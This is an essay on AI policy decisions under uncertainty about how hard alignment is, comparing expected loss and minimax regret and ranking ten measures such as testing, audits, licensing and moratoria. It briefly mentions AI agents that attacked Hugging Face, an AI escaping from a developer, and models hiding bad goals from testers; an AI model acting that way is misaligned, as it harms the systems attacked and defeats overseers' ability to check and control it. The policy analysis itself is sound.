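### The cheapest choice on average

Let p be the probability that alignment is hard. On average, doing nothing loses 1,000p, preparing loses 1 + 900p, the adaptive rule loses 3 + 537p, and the pause loses 40 + 400p. The adaptive rule loses less than doing nothing when p is above about 0.65% (3/463), and less than the pause when p is below about 27% (37/137). At p = 10%, the average losses are about 57 for the adaptive rule, 80 for the pause, 91 for preparing and 100 for doing nothing.

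The upper end of that range is about 40 times the lower end, so officials can disagree widely about the danger and still agree on the adaptive rule. Surveyed AI researchers, whose median estimates of catastrophe are 5 to 10%, would probably choose it. The AI Futures Project, at 75%, would choose the pause. Forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover at 25% are near the border between the two. The pause may be the better choice for them, because alignment could be hard without a takeover following, which makes p higher than their figure.

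Preparing alone never gives the lowest expected loss. It beats doing nothing only when p is above 1%, and at those values the adaptive rule is better than both. But a government can prepare and also adopt the adaptive rule. If preparing removes a tenth of the loss that remains under the rule, it prevents 50 units of loss if alignment is hard. In expectation, that outweighs the 1 unit it takes to prepare whenever p is above 2%.

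### The smallest worst-case regret

A government that doesn't trust any estimate of p can use a different criterion, *minimax regret*. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, trace it to Leonard Savage's 1951 review of a book by the statistician Abraham Wald. Wald had studied the *maximin* rule, which is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Savage thought this too pessimistic and proposed comparing each outcome with the best one available in the same world:

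largest regret of a choice = the maximum, over all possible worlds, of (loss from that choice − smallest loss from any choice in that world)

The decision-maker then picks the choice whose largest regret is smallest. In the example, that is the pause, whose largest regret is 40, compared with 100 for the adaptive rule.

Wald's rule also favours the pause, because its worst loss, 440, is the smallest of the worst losses. If the pause cost 110 units instead of 40, the two rules would disagree. Wald's rule would still favour the pause, whose worst loss would be 510, against 540 for the adaptive rule. Savage's rule would favour the adaptive rule, because its largest regret would be 30, against 110 for the pause. The choice under Savage's rule changes once the pause costs more than 70 units.

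Average cost and minimax regret disagree in the original example because only average cost takes probabilities into account. The pause loses 37 units more than the adaptive rule if alignment is easy and 100 units less if it is hard. Minimising average cost favours the adaptive rule if alignment is likely enough to be easy, while minimax regret compares 37 with 100 directly and favours the pause. With two options and two worlds, minimax regret always gives the same answer as minimising average cost with the worlds treated as equally likely.

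Minimising average loss requires a probability that the decision-maker finds credible, while minimax regret requires only a list of possible worlds and the losses in each. Dominitz and Manski don't regard either criterion as the only intelligent choice, and each has a serious weakness when applied to AI.

The weakness of using average cost is that nobody has a good basis for p. Minimax regret gives full weight to every world on the list, even one with a one-in-a-million chance, so the dispute about probability becomes a dispute about which worlds to list. Dominitz and Manski want a realistic list, one that doesn't exclude possibilities on faith or ignore credible evidence against them. The size of the worst case also matters, and a severe enough scenario can justify almost any pause. If the loss in the hard world were 10,000 units instead of 1,000, minimax regret would favour the pause even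 at a cost of 500.

Adding an option that nobody takes can also change which option minimax regret recommends. *Decisions Under Ignorance*, a University of Washington problem set on decision theory, illustrates this oddity with desserts. A diner picks chocolate cake from a menu of chocolate cake, lemon cake and ice cream, then switches to lemon cake after learning that there is no ice cream.

The same thing can happen in the AI example. Suppose the government could also subsidise faster AI development, gaining 70 units if alignment is easy and losing 1,100 if it is hard. The subsidy has a largest regret of 660, so nobody trying to minimise their largest regret would choose it. But it improves the best available outcome in the easy world, which raises the pause's regret there to 110. The adaptive rule's largest regret is still 100, so it replaces the pause as the recommended choice. An adviser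 who drew up the list of options could steer the result this way without giving any false numbers. Comparing average costs avoids this problem, because the average loss from a pause doesn't depend on the other options.

### Mixing, and what nobody will find out

Charles Manski argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) that decision-makers often don't have to commit to a single option. A doctor who can't tell which of two treatments is better can give each to some of the patients, so that not all of them receive the worse one. Minimax regret favours this kind of division.

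In the AI example, a blend of 71% pause and 29% adaptive rule would have a largest regret of about 29 units, compared with 40 for the pause alone. If costs and protection both shrink in proportion, this resembles pausing for about eight and a half months instead of a year and relying on the adaptive rule for the remaining months. Dividing companies between the two policies would not work as dividing patients does, because if the government paused seven developers out of ten, an AI that escaped from one of the other three would endanger everybody.

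Climate researchers have used the same criterion. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) calculates the regret of each candidate policy in 100 possible states of the world and selects the one whose maximum regret is smallest. As the title indicates, seeking a policy that holds up across many models leads to faster emissions cuts. The parallel supports early action under uncertainty, but climate scientists can build their list of possible worlds from dozens of competing models and check those models against past temperatures, while there are few models of AI catastrophe and no past catastrophes to check them against.

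People who choose a precaution may also never learn how much they should regret it. Bonanno's *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state* extends Savage's rule to cases in which the decision-maker sees the outcome but not which world produced it. For example, a government that pauses and sees no catastrophe may not know whether the pause was needed. If it goes ahead and a catastrophe follows, it learns at once that it was wrong. Like the fear of blame, this difference gives officials a reason to be more cautious than they would be if they minimized average cost or followed minimax regret.

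### The case for measures that suit many futures

A report from the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, April 2026), recommends looking for measures that do reasonably well in every plausible future. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Forecasts of when it will arrive range from a few years to many decades. The report compares planning for AGI to military planning, in which officials prepare for a plausible and serious contingency without first agreeing on how likely it is.

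Sarma and colleagues start from a common argument that preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, the early spending will still have produced skilled staff and better tests. Their counterargument is that, besides the familiar drawbacks of rules and diverted money, premature rules may hamper defensive uses of AI, and the appeal to catastrophe, if taken far enough, can be used to justify nearly any spending.

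On one view, technical expertise in government, the capacity to test AI systems, a way to track their progress and forums for international coordination are useful no matter when AGI arrives. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AGI will arrive soon, so a government that adopts them should state that assumption and revisit it.

The report also bases the timing of each policy on a different kind of evidence. Security measures should respond to what a model can do, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for workers can wait until job losses are observed, but governments need years to build the programmes that deliver it.

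These recommendations are sensible, but they were made for uncertainty about dates, and a measure can suit every date without suiting both an easy and a hard world. A licensing agency founded in 2027 would be ready whether AGI came in 2030 or 2050. If alignment proved easy, it would be unnecessary as a protection against misalignment on either date. Testing capacity does well on both questions. (RAND disclosed that language models drafted most of the text, under the direction of researchers who checked and revised it.)

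The Institute for Progress applied a stricter test in August 2026. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government in July to help develop the means to "pace" automated AI research. The institute proposed preparatory steps that would meet five conditions:

1. They target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
2. They slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
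3. They cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks prove unlikely.
4. They don't put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage.
5. They don't create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

Fist, Khan and colleagues found 23 steps that they considered low-regret. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of their report, they say they aren't certain whether the benefits of pacing AI development outweigh its downsides. Their support for preparation therefore doesn't depend on believing that a slowdown will be necessary.

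Whether a step is "low regret" depends partly on whose losses count. The 23 steps include tighter export controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines, meant to lengthen the American lead over China. American chip companies would lose sales, Chinese users would lose access, and China might retaliate. Someone who doubts that a longer American lead makes the world safer could regret those controls a good deal, even if alignment were easy.

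### Ranking the real decisions

The table ranks ten measures by how much people would probably regret them if alignment proved easy, from least to most. The last column marks the rankings on which informed people disagree. Salary figures assume $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic's researchers used when comparing people with automated agents.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Can it be reversed? | Use in other scenarios | Loss if absent in the hard world | Disputed? |
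| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident reporting | Some staff time | Easily | High | Moderate | No |
| Testing capacity | At least $84 million in the US | Easily | High | High | No |
| Work on verifying agreements | About $15 million in salaries, plus equipment | Easily | Moderate | High, if states want a deal | No |
| Interpretability research | About $36 million in salaries, plus computing | Easily | Fairly high | High, if it matures in time | Partly |
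| Model security | Unknown, and rises steeply with the standard | Mostly | High | High | Only how strict |
| Mandatory audits | Perhaps $10 million per large company | By changing a law | Moderate | Moderate until methods improve | Yes |
| Licensing | About $130 million per week of delay at one large company | With difficulty | Moderate | Moderate to high | Yes |
| Limits on open-weight release | Dearer AI and fewer competitors | The limit, yes; a release, no | Moderate | Anything from small to high | Yes |
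| A single national or international project | Less competition, more concentrated power | With great difficulty | Low or harmful | Possibly high | Yes |
| Indefinite moratorium | All the benefits of more advanced AI | On paper | Low | Possibly the highest | Yes |

**Incident reporting** is first because companies already have most of the information they would report. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that it had been attacked, and five days later OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. According to the Institute for Progress, neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the case to argue for better information-sharing requirements. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require companies to report critical incidents within 72 hours.

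Incident reports would help against theft, misuse and ordinary faults as well as misalignment. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that organisations define, classify and monitor incidents differently, which makes their reports hard to compare, and it proposes a common template. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also identifies incident reporting as a weak area, along with joint response exercises among several countries. A reporting law without shared definitions would still cost little, but people would learn less from it.

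**Testing capacity** costs a bit more and does more. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main body for testing AI, at least $84 million a year. An earlier proposal from the institute would have used that sum to pay for 184 staff. Anthropic took in as much every 11 hours in the third quarter of 2026. A government without its own testers has to either set fixed rules or rely on what developers tell it.

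**Work on verifying agreements** would let rivals check each other's promises about how they use AI chips. For example, a meter on a data centre's power supply may show whether the machines are training a model or serving customers, without exposing any secrets. According to the institute, barely 50 people worldwide work on such techniques. A good test cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars. If alignment is easy, the same methods could still help companies prove that they don't train models on dangerous virology data. If alignment is hard and nobody has developed these methods, states that want an agreement may have to rely on intrusive inspections or on shutting whole data centres.

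**Interpretability research** ranks below testing mainly because its success is less certain. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) calls mechanistic interpretability, one branch of the field, necessary but not yet sufficient for verifying claims when a mistake could be grave. Supporters expect interpretability to find bad goals that a model hides from its testers. Sceptics can point out that about 120 people already worked on it in 2025 while other safety problems had almost nobody. If alignment is easy, the main regret would be that these people could have worked on something else, but their research would still have useful by-products, such as cheap detectors of misuse.

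**Model security** would matter even more in one respect if alignment were easy, because a thief who stole an aligned model would get a system that obeys the thief. Few people therefore oppose protecting the weights, but people disagree about how much protection is worthwhile. Stopping ordinary criminals is normal business practice, but stopping a powerful state's intelligence service may require isolated computers and strict limits on access to information, which would slow every researcher in the company.

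**Mandatory audits** are the first measure in the table that could be premature. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the severe-risk tests and outside audits in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework rely on methods that don't exist yet. Auditors also lack access. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* compared the access needed to check different safety claims with what outside evaluators usually received under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. In each of its main cases, evaluators had too little access to check every claim.

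An audit that can't find the problem wastes money if alignment is easy and gives false comfort if it is hard. Supporters can reply that until a law requires audits, companies won't open their systems and nobody will pay to develop better methods. Both arguments favour passing the law early and enforcing it later, provided somebody uses the time to develop the methods. Illinois has such a delay, since its audit duty begins in 2028.

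**Licensing** is the first measure that lets officials stop a particular model before it exists. That power is valuable if alignment is hard, but if alignment is easy, licensing delays better products and may keep newcomers out. A licence required only of the richest developers would exclude few firms. Where licensing ranks depends largely on how fast the agency decides and whether it can relax its own requirements.

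**Limits on open-weight release** could fall almost anywhere in the lower half of the table. They would weaken the competition that keeps prices down, but nobody can recall or repair a published model. A single country's limit protects little, though, if developers elsewhere soon publish something similar.

**A single project** would put the most advanced AI under one national or international organisation. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) explain in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that developers racing each other may spend less on safety research, refuse to wait for controls to be tested, and reject control methods that use a lot of computing power. A developer without rivals would face less of this pressure. They also mention centralising control of a dangerous technology as one way to stabilise the world if states can't coordinate.

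If alignment is easy, a single project would give its owners obedient systems that nobody else could match. The owners might never give up that advantage, even after everyone accepted that the original danger did not exist. A project run jointly by many countries would reduce this worry, but its members would have to agree on who gives the systems orders.

**An indefinite moratorium** ranks last because, if nobody lifted it, people would lose everything that aligned superintelligence could have provided. Yudkowsky and Soares would rank it first, since they expect building superintelligence with present methods would kill everyone.

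Decision theorists agree that nobody should choose a *dominated* option, one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. A moratorium with no exit condition looks dominated by an equally strict one that ends when developers meet a published standard. Both give the same protection if alignment is hard, and the second also ends if alignment is easy. Defenders of the indefinite version must therefore argue that any exit condition would weaken the moratorium, for example because lobbyists would get the standard lowered. That fear is reasonable, as the erosion of Anthropic's pledge to pause suggests, but technical evidence that alignment is hard would not be enough to establish a claim about politics.

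### Are the cheap measures too weak?

The five measures at the top of the table resemble "prepare" in the worked example. If alignment proves hard, preparation alone leads to a loss of 901 out of 1,000. Someone who chose only cheap measures would have almost no regret if alignment is easy and a regret of 461 if it is hard.

Several measures together could do better. Suppose each costs 1 unit and removes a tenth of the loss that remains. Five of them would reduce the loss in the hard world to about 595, still worse than the adaptive rule's 540. Eight would reduce it to about 438, slightly better than the pause, and would cost only 8 units if alignment were easy. Real measures would probably reduce the loss by less, because they overlap. For example, testers and incident reports may catch the same faults and miss the same hidden ones.

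A more basic problem is that most cheap measures produce information, which prevents a catastrophe only if somebody acts on it. Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators of AI progress as trip wires that would trigger an automatic response. They note that AI has passed professional exams and beaten tests that were supposed to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. If governments reacted to later warnings in the same way, better tests would measure the danger more accurately but do little to prevent it.

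Cheap measures could also make stronger ones less likely by letting politicians claim they have dealt with the problem. The Institute for Progress, by contrast, expects that a serious incident would lead an unprepared government to adopt crude measures, and cites a recent proposal to ban AI data centres. There is little evidence for either prediction, though the 1976 vaccination campaign gives the institute some support, because officials had prepared no intermediate option.

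Lack of time may be the most serious difficulty. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of their preparations would not be ready in time if the shortest credible forecasts were right. Some heads of AI companies expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, and the Institute for Progress reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI research to be fully automated by 2028. On those forecasts, an agency that gets its first full budget in late 2027 and needs two years to hire and train its staff would be ready too late. Sarma and colleagues conclude that governments should start immediately and favour whatever they can finish quickly. Someone who finds those forecasts credible and thinks alignment is probably hard could reasonably conclude that only a pause would give enough time, even though it costs more.

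### Acting before there is proof

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law doesn't allow governments to wait for the proof of danger that critics of precautions often ask for. They rely on the precautionary principle from environmental law, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing prevention when the harm could be irreversible. They regard it as a general principle of international law and argue that, combined with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

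Their case doesn't require a high probability. They accept that most experts who warn of extinction don't call it likely, and rely on the scale of the harm. They also acknowledge that lawyers still debate the precise content of the principle. (Druzin himself signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI.)

Even if the legal argument is right, it doesn't establish which of the ten measures a state must take. A government could adopt an incident-reporting law and claim that it had done its duty. The right to life can also be used to argue against a moratorium, because a patient who would die during one, and whom a more advanced AI might have saved, has the same right as a possible victim of misaligned AI. The principle is a good answer to the objection that there should be no rule without proof, but choosing a rule still requires comparing losses.

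Manski makes a related argument about medical trials. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% chance of approving a treatment that is no better than the old one, and a 10 to 20% chance of missing one that is. He objects that nothing in the theory justifies those percentages and that they ignore how much harm each mistake does. In the worked example, the adaptive rule is a better bet than doing nothing once p, the probability that alignment is hard, exceeds 0.65%. Anyone who waited until scientists were 95% sure that alignment was hard would be requiring a probability about 150 times higher than the decision needs. The same reasoning counts against the pause when p is between 0.65% and 27%, because the danger is then large enough to justify acting but not to justify the most expensive action.

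### Decisions not to act

Doing nothing causes no regret if alignment is easy. With a 10% chance that alignment is hard (p = 10%), it will therefore look like the best choice nine times out of ten. But doing nothing is still a decision, and parts of it are hard to reverse.

Suppose a government skips preparation, saving 1 unit, and the danger later becomes obvious. It imposes a pause at once, but nobody can verify that developers are obeying, so the pause cuts the loss by 20% instead of 60%. The government loses 840 in total, while one that had prepared would lose 441, including the 1 unit spent on preparation. The difference is 399, so preparation is worthwhile if there is more than about a 0.25% chance that alignment is hard and that people find out in time to pause. This example counts no benefit of preparation other than making a later pause work better.

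Money can't quickly replace the missing years. Congress could pay for 184 testers in 2029, but they would not have worked together before, and they might not have access to the 2026 models if the companies had retired them. They could not reconstruct how faults had changed from one generation of models to the next.

That record could also help end unneeded precautions if alignment were easy. If a strict rule costs $10 billion a year, as in an earlier example, ending it one year sooner would save about 120 times the proposed yearly budget for testing. People who expect alignment to be easy therefore have as much reason as anyone to want the tests to begin early.

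Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case of an irreversible step. When the US government restricted Fable 5, Anthropic could switch it off for everyone. Had the company published the weights, thousands of people might have kept running their own copies, with or without safeguards. If the model had proved to have a dangerous fault, Anthropic could have warned them but not repaired their copies.

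Withholding the weights, by contrast, loses only time, and the protection it gives is temporary too. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese and open-weight models are around eight months behind the frontier, while Epoch AI earlier estimated three. Once somebody else has published an equally capable model, keeping the first one closed protects hardly anyone. A government could therefore get most of the protection by requiring only a few months' delay, and only for models well beyond the best ones already published. During those months, outsiders could test the model and defenders could use it to find and repair weaknesses. A permanent ban on open models would add years of higher prices, and would mainly protect people from systems they could already get elsewhere.
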